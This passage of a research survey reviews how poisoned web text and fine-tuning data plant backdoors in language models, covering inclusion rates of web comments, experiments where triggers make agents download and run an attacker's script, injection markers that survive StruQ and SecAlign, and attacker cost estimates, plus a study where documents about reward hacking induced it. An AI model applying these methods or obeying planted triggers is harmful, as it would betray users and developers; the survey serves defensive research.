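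Graf and colleagues stress that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is less informative than it looks because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the finished dataset. It also assumes an attacker who comments on every available page. If 250 documents are enough, Wikipedia's small share offers little protection either, since 6.5% of the English edition would be several hundred thousand articles.

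Developers could block injection through comments by removing comment sections when they extract text, but this would also remove the main content of forums and question-and-answer sites. Graf and colleagues also suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of the page, or comparing successive crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier.

### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that an attacker can't get text into training sets by buying advertisements, even though advertising networks could place that text on thousands of other people's websites. The page that the crawler stores doesn't include the advertisement's text.

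They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders that a browser would fill by running a program. None of the slots contained a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser so that the advertisements could appear. About three-quarters of the slots now held a frame, a separate page displayed inside the main one, and the main page's extracted text didn't include the frame's contents. Another 5.6% put text in the main page, but it was automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, not anything an advertiser had written.

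This result covers advertisements that networks place automatically. Sponsored articles are different because the site publishes them as ordinary text. The hotel owner from the earlier example could pay a travel site for a favourable article, and a crawler would collect it like any other.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of planted text taken from earlier pretraining experiments. They took pages that had already passed every filter, split them into passages of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

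| Planted text | Pages tested | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by a garbled answer | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repetition of the question | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, harmful content 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 300 | 65.3% |

When a model rewrites text as clean prose, it removes odd strings but mostly preserves meaning, so false claims mostly survive. In the third case, rewriting would usually break the backdoor by removing its trigger, but the harmful answer would often stay in the training data.

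The benchmark of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, and rewriting almost always destroys that kind of poison. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need to try more than 15 million random pages to place 250 working examples. Placing 250 copies of a false claim would take fewer than 300,000 pages, but the experiment behind the benchmark didn't test whether that many copies would change what a model says. A 38-word comment on someone else's page is also a weaker dose than a document the attacker wrote for the purpose.

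Graf and colleagues tested one rewriting model with one set of instructions. Developers may also keep the original pages alongside the rewritten ones. None of the four kinds was an ordinary indirect prompt injection, so it isn't known whether a command addressed to an AI assistant would remain a command, become a description of one or disappear.

### Different hiding places

The two attacks may need to be hidden in different places. This is an inference from separate studies, since nobody has reported running the injections found on the web through a training pipeline.

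About 70% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues validated were in places that a browser never displays. Just over half of all validated instances were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page itself. Others were in comments in the page's code or in metadata for search engines. An agent may read all of this if its software passes on the server's whole response, but a training pipeline normally tries to discard it. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains that text extraction is meant to remove clutter such as navigation bars, hidden elements and styling.

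Text in a header or a programmer's comment could therefore work against a browsing agent but never reach a training set. A visible reader comment has a fair chance of surviving extraction, but the site's owner and readers can see it and may remove it.

The hotel owner's white paragraph falls between these cases because only its colour hides it. An extraction program that reads the page's code without rendering it could easily keep the paragraph. Some attackers could therefore use the same text to target both agents and models in training, though wording that works as a command to an agent may teach a model very little during training.

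### How far the estimate applies

Graf and colleagues' figure of 0.13% applies to one extraction program and one set of filters, and other choices could give a very different result. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the same pages through three popular extraction programs and filtered each version the same way. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one. The open training sets DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC each use a different one of these programs, so a comment that reaches one training set may be missing from the other two.

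Li, Gardner and colleagues recommend combining the output of several extraction programs, which increased the amount of usable text by up to 71% without lowering test scores. The method would probably also help an attacker, because a planted comment would have several chances to be extracted. Developers still have a reason to adopt it, because they are short of good web text.

Dolma 3's language filter blocks most poison in languages other than English, but a developer building a model for a smaller language would keep pages in that language, including poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues suggest that such models may be easier to poison because there is less legitimate text to offset the attacker's.

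The largest uncertainty is about the leading laboratories, which don't publish their training data or the details of their filters. They may run their own crawlers, license text from publishers or remove comments altogether, so the rate for their models could be higher or lower than 0.13%. Graf and colleagues have published their code, so a laboratory could insert harmless marked comments into stored pages and count how many come out of its own pipeline, without disclosing its data.

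## Experiments that poison pretraining

Planted text that reaches a training set may still have no effect on the model. To measure the effect, researchers pretrain models from scratch on data that includes their own poison, then test them. Pretraining is expensive, so they use models far smaller than those of leading developers. The largest in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts).

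### Four payloads at 0.1% of tokens

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which the attacker supplied 0.1%. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five other models, because a real attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with examples of good answers and then with pairs of better and worse ones.

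Three of the four payloads depended on a trigger string. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its private prompt, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model prefer one product to a rival, or state a false fact, whenever a user asked for the comparison.

The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after post-training. In models above a billion parameters, the prompt-repeating backdoor leaked more than a handwritten attack did on clean models. The planted preferences also survived post-training. The backdoor for harmful requests did not, although its trigger often made the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues then lowered the share of poisoned data for the gibberish backdoor alone and still saw a clear effect at 0.001% of tokens, or one million out of 100 billion.

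### 250 documents

The larger the training set, the more text an attacker must plant to poison a fixed share of it. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, which few attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs to poison a share of the data or only a certain number of documents.

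The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and token count with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

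To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, which is calculated from the same probabilities as the training loss:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Souly and colleagues appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

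With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, a share more than 20 times smaller, yet the attack was no weaker. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training in every model, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

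Souly and colleagues' results fit Zhang and colleagues' fairly well. Souly and colleagues' attack, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' version clearly worked with a million tokens but not with 100,000.

The finding is often stated more broadly than the experiment supports. For example, Davies and Gal (2025), in a short announcement with the same title as the paper, write that 250 documents can create a backdoor regardless of model size but don't mention that the payload was gibberish. Gibberish is probably one of the easiest payloads to teach, because any model can produce it and the output doesn't have to make sense.

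Souly and colleagues did try one harder payload, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. When they continued training on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to explain the pattern.

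They also gave the poisoned Pythia model simulated safety training, consisting of German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the training targeted the payload directly, which a developer can't do without knowing about the backdoor. Ordinary safety training does target one common payload, compliance with harmful requests, which may be why that backdoor was the one that didn't survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

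In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results. By that formula, adding 100 times as much clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four.

### From a stated rule to behaviour

The poisoned documents in these experiments contained examples of the behaviour. Documents that only describe it, for example by stating that a certain assistant answers in German, might also work. The model uses the same weights to predict text about the assistant and to answer as the assistant, so learning to predict such text can change how it answers.

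Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one named Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked a question in English, and the model passed if it replied in German.

Berglund and colleagues first described each chatbot in a single sentence and repeated it 300 times. The model scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, the score rose to 17%. An attacker might therefore have more success rephrasing a sentence on each of thousands of pages than pasting the same one on all of them.

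Even the smallest GPT-3 models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them. Combining facts from two documents was also harder for models. When the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, the best model scored 9%.

A planted description can also affect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. Berglund and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews, with a reward for positive ones and a much larger, undisclosed reward for writing in German. A model trained on the Pangolin documents soon wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model trained without them never discovered the larger reward.

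In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) achieved much stronger effects with longer and more varied documents. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). The altered model used the false temperature even when it wasn't asked about it, such as when writing code for a smart oven.

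Models generally accepted the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For a fixed number of documents, more variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions but helped it apply the fact in other contexts. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. Models accepted obviously false facts less consistently. A model trained to accept a wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An attacker's rule about an obscure string or file path would not contradict anything the model has already learned, so it should be easier to implant.

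Documents about a model's own behaviour can have a similar effect. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring could make Claude do so more or less often, even though the documents contained no examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Developers have begun to test this effect for their own purposes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended character before fine-tuning them. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on.

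Most of these experiments add documents after pretraining, where they make up a large share of the new training data. They don't show that a model would adopt a stated rule if those documents made up only one in a thousand pretraining tokens, or that the rule would survive all later training.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens from the web dataset FineWeb. The models used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. The researchers then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's terminal.

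The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same memorised command could later do something different.

The experiments compared two triggers. One was a sequence of rare punctuation marks that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it in something the agent will read. The other was any file path that includes the name of a particular AI company. Users and programs on that company's computers would supply this trigger themselves.

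The experiments also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were imitation chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note explaining that a system now runs the command when it finds a certain path. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds, covering 10,000 topics in many styles, including changelogs and forum answers.

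Post-training used no poisoned data and had three stages. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 144,000 examples of terminal work, general assistance and safe answers, then trained them to prefer safe answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts and sampled 32 answers to each prompt. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. The second is the share of all answers that contained it, or the chance of success on a single try. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

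| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, file path | 13.1% / 0.7% | 51.9% / 10.9% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| Declarations, rare string | 2.1% / 0.1% | 4.0% / 0.4% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| Demonstrations, file path | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 3.2% / 0.1% |
| Demonstrations, rare string | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. For the largest model with declarations and the file-path trigger, the success rate in 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, then barely changed. Hu and colleagues think the early rate was low because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and that it could act on the planted rule once fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent.

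The poison was also hard to notice. Poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general benchmarks and terminal tasks. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers on terminal tasks without a trigger.

The rare-string attack combines training-time injection with indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants the rule in the training data and later puts the string in a support ticket, chat message or log file that the agent will read. The string contains no instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions would miss it, though a filter for unusual characters might catch it.

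The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably overstates the advantage of an ordinary trigger, because Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a computer system, and the published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, which is close to what the payload does. For the rare string, they excluded requests to download or install anything, since these might set off the backdoor by themselves. They also don't describe testing the same setup requests without the company's name in the path, so some of the success may come from the kind of request rather than the trigger.

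It is also unclear why declarations worked so much better than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding, which later chat training easily overwrites, while a declaration teaches something closer to a fact. This fits the work on implanted facts, but variety could also explain the difference, since the declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20. The declarations also put the trigger and the exact command close together, so the model may simply have learned to associate the two strings. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fixed commands, not attacks in which the model has to work out what to do.

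The models were also weak agents. Even the largest matched the reference command exactly on only 11.5% of ordinary terminal tasks. Hu and colleagues scored the text of the answers without running the commands. A second model judged that nearly all of the commands from models trained on declarations would have worked if pasted into a terminal. Many real agents need permission before running a command, or run it in a sandbox.

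### One try and 32 tries

It makes sense to count a prompt containing the file path as a success if any of 32 answers contains the command, because an agent at the targeted company might see such paths every day and the attacker needs it to run the command only once. The single-try rate matters more for a string sent in one email, because the agent may read the email only once. That rate was 1.8% for the rare string.

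The attack's successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs. If every answer had a 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²), but only 10.5% did. Among those prompts, about 17% of answers contained the command.

The random seed used in training also made a large difference. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with declarations and the file path, the success rate in 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in seed.

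This matters most for the lower doses, which Hu and colleagues tested with one run each. With 2,500 declarations, or 0.0005% of tokens, the rare string worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts against the largest model. It worked on 0.07% of individual tries, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. With 50,000 declarations, the rate in 32 tries was lower, at 0.8%. The same model never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to show how success depends on dose. With 250 documents, the number that was enough to produce gibberish, the attack failed in all five runs.

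### Does a larger model make the attack easier?

Souly and colleagues found that model size made no difference, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach a training set, also trained their own models and found that fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from the larger ones.

Their poison consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. They tested each model on answers it hadn't seen in training, checking whether it gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's company or to the same text with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often models favoured the attacker's company when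 0.1% of their training tokens were poisoned than when none were.

| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The poisoned texts in these runs had labels for the user and the assistant. Removing the labels would make the texts look more like real comments, but without labels, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning (−0.3 points).

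The amount of poison doesn't explain the fading, because Graf and colleagues poisoned a fixed share of the tokens. The largest model therefore saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest, about 52 million tokens compared with 2.6 million. Lack of variety in the poison may be part of the reason. Each run used only 40 handwritten texts, so at roughly 50 tokens per text, the largest model would have seen each one about 26,000 times. Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that repeating the same wording teaches a model little that it can use elsewhere.

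The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. All of Souly and colleagues' successful attacks were far above their threshold, so their test could easily have missed a difference between sizes. Graf and colleagues tested only 20 unseen questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a change of two or three points is hard to distinguish from noise. But the number of tries can't explain Hu and colleagues' trend, because the single-try rate also rose with size, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%.

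The amount of clean data may matter more. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. In their main design, Souly and colleagues increased the data with model size. Hu and colleagues also made a few runs of that kind. With 50,000 declarations and the rare string, success in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results don't show a steady rise, but there was only one run at each size, so the differences could easily be chance. The 20.8%, for example, is well above the 4.0% average for the same model size with ten times as many poisoned documents.

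Differences between the payloads seem the most likely explanation. Any model can produce gibberish, so size gives no advantage. Recognising a kind of file path in an unfamiliar request and answering with a working command takes more ability. Berglund and colleagues also found that larger models were better at acting on stated rules. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but they saw no clear pattern with size for the other payloads.

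Planted behaviour may be more likely to survive post-training when the clean examples don't cover it. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely includes a particular company's file paths, so it would do little to remove a rule about them. It does include many answers to questions and requests for advice, which could weaken a planted preference. This explanation would fit Graf and colleagues' results, the failure of the harmful-request backdoor, and the success of the simulated safety training on Pythia. It fits less well with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

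Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. They could be right, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A more informative experiment would test one payload at several model sizes, keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training data grows with the model. Each size would need several runs, and every run would need the same post-training.

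### What the doses would cost an attacker

Graf and colleagues estimate an inclusion rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wants n documents in a training set has to try about n ÷ 0.0013 randomly chosen pages. The table shows the results for the doses used in the experiments. The last column is based on the assumptions that the amount of text matters instead of the number of documents, and that a comment contains about 50 tokens.

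| Dose and result | Attempts, one comment per document | Attempts to plant the same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents: gibberish at every size, tested before post-training | 190,000 | 6.5 million |
| 250 documents: no success with the terminal command | 190,000 | 770,000 |
| 2,500 documents: terminal command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, rare string | 1.9 million | 7.7 million |
| About 500,000 documents: terminal command on 92.7% of prompts in 32 tries with the file path, 10.5% with the rare string | 385 million | 1.5 billion |

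The first three doses seem within reach of someone who runs spam-posting software. The last would require a huge campaign, even if the attacker skipped pages without a comment section and so needed only about 13 million comments.

These figures are very rough, because a comment is much shorter than the documents in the experiments and appears on a page about something else. No experiment has tested whether a model adopts a rule stated in fragments like that.

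The figures also assume that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found evidence for this in attacks that make a model output gibberish, but Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% with a training set of only 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion. If the attack needed 0.1% of that, the attacker would have to plant about 74 million documents. That would take 57 billion comment attempts, many times the number of pages in a monthly Common Crawl snapshot. For some other attacks, researchers have found that the share matters more than the number.

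Instead of relying on comments, attackers who own websites can publish whole documents, keep them online until a crawler arrives, and adjust them to pass the filters that some developers have made public. Writing the documents is cheap. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 to generate 20 million tokens of documents with one model, and about $16 with a cheaper one. At those prices, the 100 million tokens in Hu and colleagues' full dose would cost between $80 and $400.

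Getting half a million pages from a few websites into a training set would be harder, because developers remove near-duplicates and can block whole domains. Hu and colleagues added their documents directly to FineWeb, which had already been filtered, so their results don't show how many would have survived curation. If a developer uses a model to rewrite pages in cleaner prose, declarations in ordinary technical prose would probably survive more often than gibberish, which rewriting almost always destroys. But the attack also needs the attacker's exact web address to survive, and the model might well leave it out.

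## Experiments that poison fine-tuning to help later injections

Hu and colleagues planted a rule in pretraining data that tied a trigger to a payload they had chosen in advance. An attacker who can add examples to fine-tuning data does not need to choose the payload in advance. The examples can train a model to obey instructions it finds in outside material, so the attacker can use a different payload for each victim.

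In the hotel owner's case, the examples would show an assistant ignoring the user's question and following a specially marked sentence in a document. Once a developer had trained a model on them, the owner would put the same marks around the white paragraph. The owner could use that paragraph to request a top ranking this year and bad reviews of a rival next year.

Fine-tuning data suits this attack partly because the datasets are small, so a few hundred poisoned examples can make up a noticeable share of one. The same examples would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

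### Virtual prompt injection

An early version of the idea fixed the instruction in advance. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to act on chosen topics as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's prompt. They defined the behaviour of the poisoned model M as

M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x is in Xₜ

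M(x) = response to x, otherwise

Here x is the user's request, Xₜ is the set of requests on the chosen topic, p is the hidden instruction (the "virtual prompt"), and ⊕ joins two pieces of text.

To make the poison, the researchers had ChatGPT write questions about the topic. They added the hidden instruction to each question and collected answers from a stronger OpenAI model. Then they deleted the instruction, leaving only the question and the slanted answer. A model trained on these pairs has to learn the instruction's effect from the answers alone.

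The attack targeted Alpaca 7B, a chatbot fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of those examples (0.1%) with poisoned ones raised the share of negative answers about a well-known politician from 0% to 40%. With 520 poisoned examples the share was 44.5%, and adding more made little difference. The model that wrote the poisoned examples gave negative answers 44% of the time when it had the instruction in its prompt.

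Clean Alpaca gave negative answers only 11% of the time when the researchers put the instruction in its prompt. Poisoning the training data was therefore about four times as effective as an actual injection, but this gap is due as much to Alpaca's poor ability to follow added instructions as to the strength of the attack. A current model would probably follow them more often.

The results varied with the payload. Negative answers about a technology company rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%, perhaps because the pretraining data contained so much about abortion. A payload that inserted an irrelevant line into Python code worked 39.6% of the time, and less often on a larger model.

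*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls virtual prompt injection the state of the art among attacks triggered by a subject. Despite its name, it replaces a later injection rather than helping one. Li and colleagues consider it more persistent and stealthier than indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to deliver anything while the model is in use. However, the attacker can't revise the instruction after training.

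Newer models are also vulnerable to this kind of poison. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to mention a chosen subject, such as a country, whenever it did a certain writing task. In 11 of the 12 models, the attack success rate passed 70% in the most favourable of 16 set-ups. The average over all models and set-ups was 38.8%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without trying every set-up on the victim's model. Model size had no consistent effect.

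### Preference data with the labels reversed

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, did not specify a payload in advance. Their method, PoisonedAlign, mainly targets preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a worse one. The poisoned examples need not contain anything harmful. To make one, they joined two ordinary questions with the kind of text injections use, such as a false claim that the first task is finished, and labelled the answer to the second question as the preferred one.

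PoisonedAlign trains a model to prefer the answer to an injected request over the answer to the user's request. SecAlign, a defence, uses the same training formula, also on prompts in which one instruction interrupts another, but trains the opposite preference.

The researchers trained four open models on 1,000 preference examples, with and without 100 poisoned ones. They then injected one task into another, using every pairing of seven tasks such as spam detection and summarising. Their strict score counts an attack as successful only if the model does the injected task correctly and doesn't do the user's task. A looser score requires only that the model does the injected task correctly.

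Against Llama-3-8B, the strict score for a combined attack, which joins several standard tricks, rose from 0.37 to 0.70 on average. The looser score rose from 0.56 to 0.71. More than half of the 0.33 increase in the strict score therefore came from cases where the model would previously have done both tasks but now abandoned the user's. This still matters, because the attacker fully controls an answer in which the model does only the injected task.

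Other models changed less. The strict score rose by 0.26 for Gemma-7B, 0.08 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for Falcon-7B. Shao and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions well are easier to corrupt this way. They also poisoned GPT-4o mini through a commercial fine-tuning service, using single good answers instead of preferences. Its strict score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 on the same dataset.

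PoisonedAlign has no secret trigger. Poisoned data made with one style of injection also made the model more vulnerable to four simpler styles. This is convenient for the attacker, but it helps every other attacker equally and makes the damage easier to find. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed, from 63.4% to 63.6%, so a developer who ran only such tests would miss the damage, which testing for prompt injection before and after training could reveal.

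Shao and colleagues didn't test defences designed for prompt injection. SecAlign might repair much of the damage, because it would train the model on similar prompts with the labels the right way round.

### A backdoor that survives the defences

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested whether a secret trigger could survive that kind of repair. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who built StruQ.) In their set-up, each input x contains the user's instruction s and some outside data d. The attacker can add an injected instruction sʲ to the data, with a short marker t on either side of it. If Xₜ is the set of inputs that contain a marked instruction, the backdoored model should behave as follows:

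M(x) = response to sʲ, if x is in Xₜ

M(x) = response to s, otherwise

This resembles the definition of virtual prompt injection, in which the attacker chose p before training. But sʲ is part of the input, so the attacker can wait until the attack to write it.

A poisoned training example consists of an ordinary instruction, the marker, a second ordinary instruction, the marker again, and then the first instruction repeated. The answer responds only to the second instruction. Repeating the first instruction teaches the model to ignore it even when it comes last. The repetition also makes the text more predictable, which helps it get past filters that look for odd wording.

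Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on 100,000 examples, of which they had poisoned 2%, or 2,000. They then played the part of a careful developer and trained the models again with StruQ or SecAlign, on about 20,000 examples. Finally, they measured how often injected instructions worked in four tasks:

- A phishing task, in which the model had to output a given web address.
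- An advertising task, in which it had to promote a company.
- A general task with simple unrelated questions.
- An extraction task, in which it had to reveal a password that its standing instructions told it to protect.

The table shows attack success rates after SecAlign, with one answer per test prompt. The first figure in each cell is for the best of five ordinary injection methods, and the second is for the backdoor.

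| Task | Test prompts | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 500 | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0% / 98.2% |
| Advertising | 500 | 1.8% / 100% | 1.8% / 50.0% | 1.4% / 100% |
| General questions | 160 | 0% / 99.4% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 90.0% |
| Password extraction | 208 | 9.6% / 60.6% | 55.8% / 63.5% | 11.5% / 59.1% |

StruQ did no better against the backdoor. On the phishing task, it limited the success rate of ordinary injections to between 7.0% and 39.4%, depending on the model, but the backdoor still succeeded at least 96.4% of the time. Simpler defences, such as repeating the user's instruction after the data, had no effect on the backdoor in the phishing and advertising tasks.

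The ordinary injections were all handwritten. Stronger attackers have beaten SecAlign without a backdoor by tuning their text to the model, so the table overstates how safe a clean model would be. But tuning usually takes many attempts, while an attacker who knows the marker can write the instruction in plain words and expect it to work the first time.

Users are likely to notice the attack. In tests without defences, a backdoored model answered the user's original question less than 1% of the time. Someone who asks about a museum and gets only a web address will probably suspect a fault. An attacker might avoid this by adding a request to answer the user's question to the injected instruction, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it. They also tested only written answers. In an agent, limits on tools and permissions would still apply, as they do to any other injection.

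### Why later training misses the trigger

StruQ and SecAlign both train on examples in which a stray instruction s₂ appears in the data. The attack adds the marker:

Defensive training: instruction s₁, data d ⊕ s₂

Attack: instruction s, data d ⊕ t ⊕ sʲ ⊕ t

The defensive loss is a sum over examples of the first kind, none of which contains the trigger. A model can lower this loss by learning to ignore stray instructions that have no trigger around them. Training doesn't directly penalise the backdoor, because the loss is the same whether or not the model still obeys instructions that do have the trigger.

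That allows the backdoor to survive but doesn't guarantee it. Neural networks generalise, so training one to ignore unmarked instructions can also weaken its response to marked ones. This may have happened with Mistral on the advertising task, where SecAlign halved the backdoor's success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of SecAlign's training examples resembled requests for advertisements.

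StruQ clearly weakened the backdoor when few examples were poisoned. Qwen2-7B was about as vulnerable on the phishing task with 0.5% of the examples poisoned as with 2%. With 0.1%, or 100 examples, the backdoor worked about 70% of the time without defences but only about 7% after StruQ. The best ordinary injection worked 25.2% of the time against Qwen2-7B under the same defence, so an attacker who could plant only 100 examples would have gained nothing.

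These tests kept the total at 100,000 examples, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. Souly and colleagues found in other fine-tuning experiments that the number mattered much more than the share. If that holds here, a few hundred poisoned examples might be enough even in a much larger dataset.

A developer who knew the marker could remove the backdoor fairly easily by adding marked instructions to the defensive training and rewarding the model for ignoring them. Without that knowledge, the developer could surround stray instructions with many different random strings and hope the model learns to ignore instructions with the real marker too. Chen and colleagues don't report trying this.

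### Agents and reinforcement learning

Poisoned fine-tuning can also make an agent respond to a trigger in a tool's output. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 coding tasks plus poisoned versions of some of them. If the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, such as a file, the agent would issue a harmful command, fixed during training, alongside or instead of its normal work.

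The attack needed many poisoned examples. It never worked in unfamiliar code repositories when they numbered 10% of the clean examples or fewer. At 25%, average success ranged from 32.7% to 63.4%, and at 50% from 84.1% to 94.8%. The poisoned examples also had to include reasoning in which the model openly acknowledged the trigger, so a user who read the agent's reasoning might notice the attack. Without that reasoning, success fell to 1% or less even at the highest proportion of poisoned examples.

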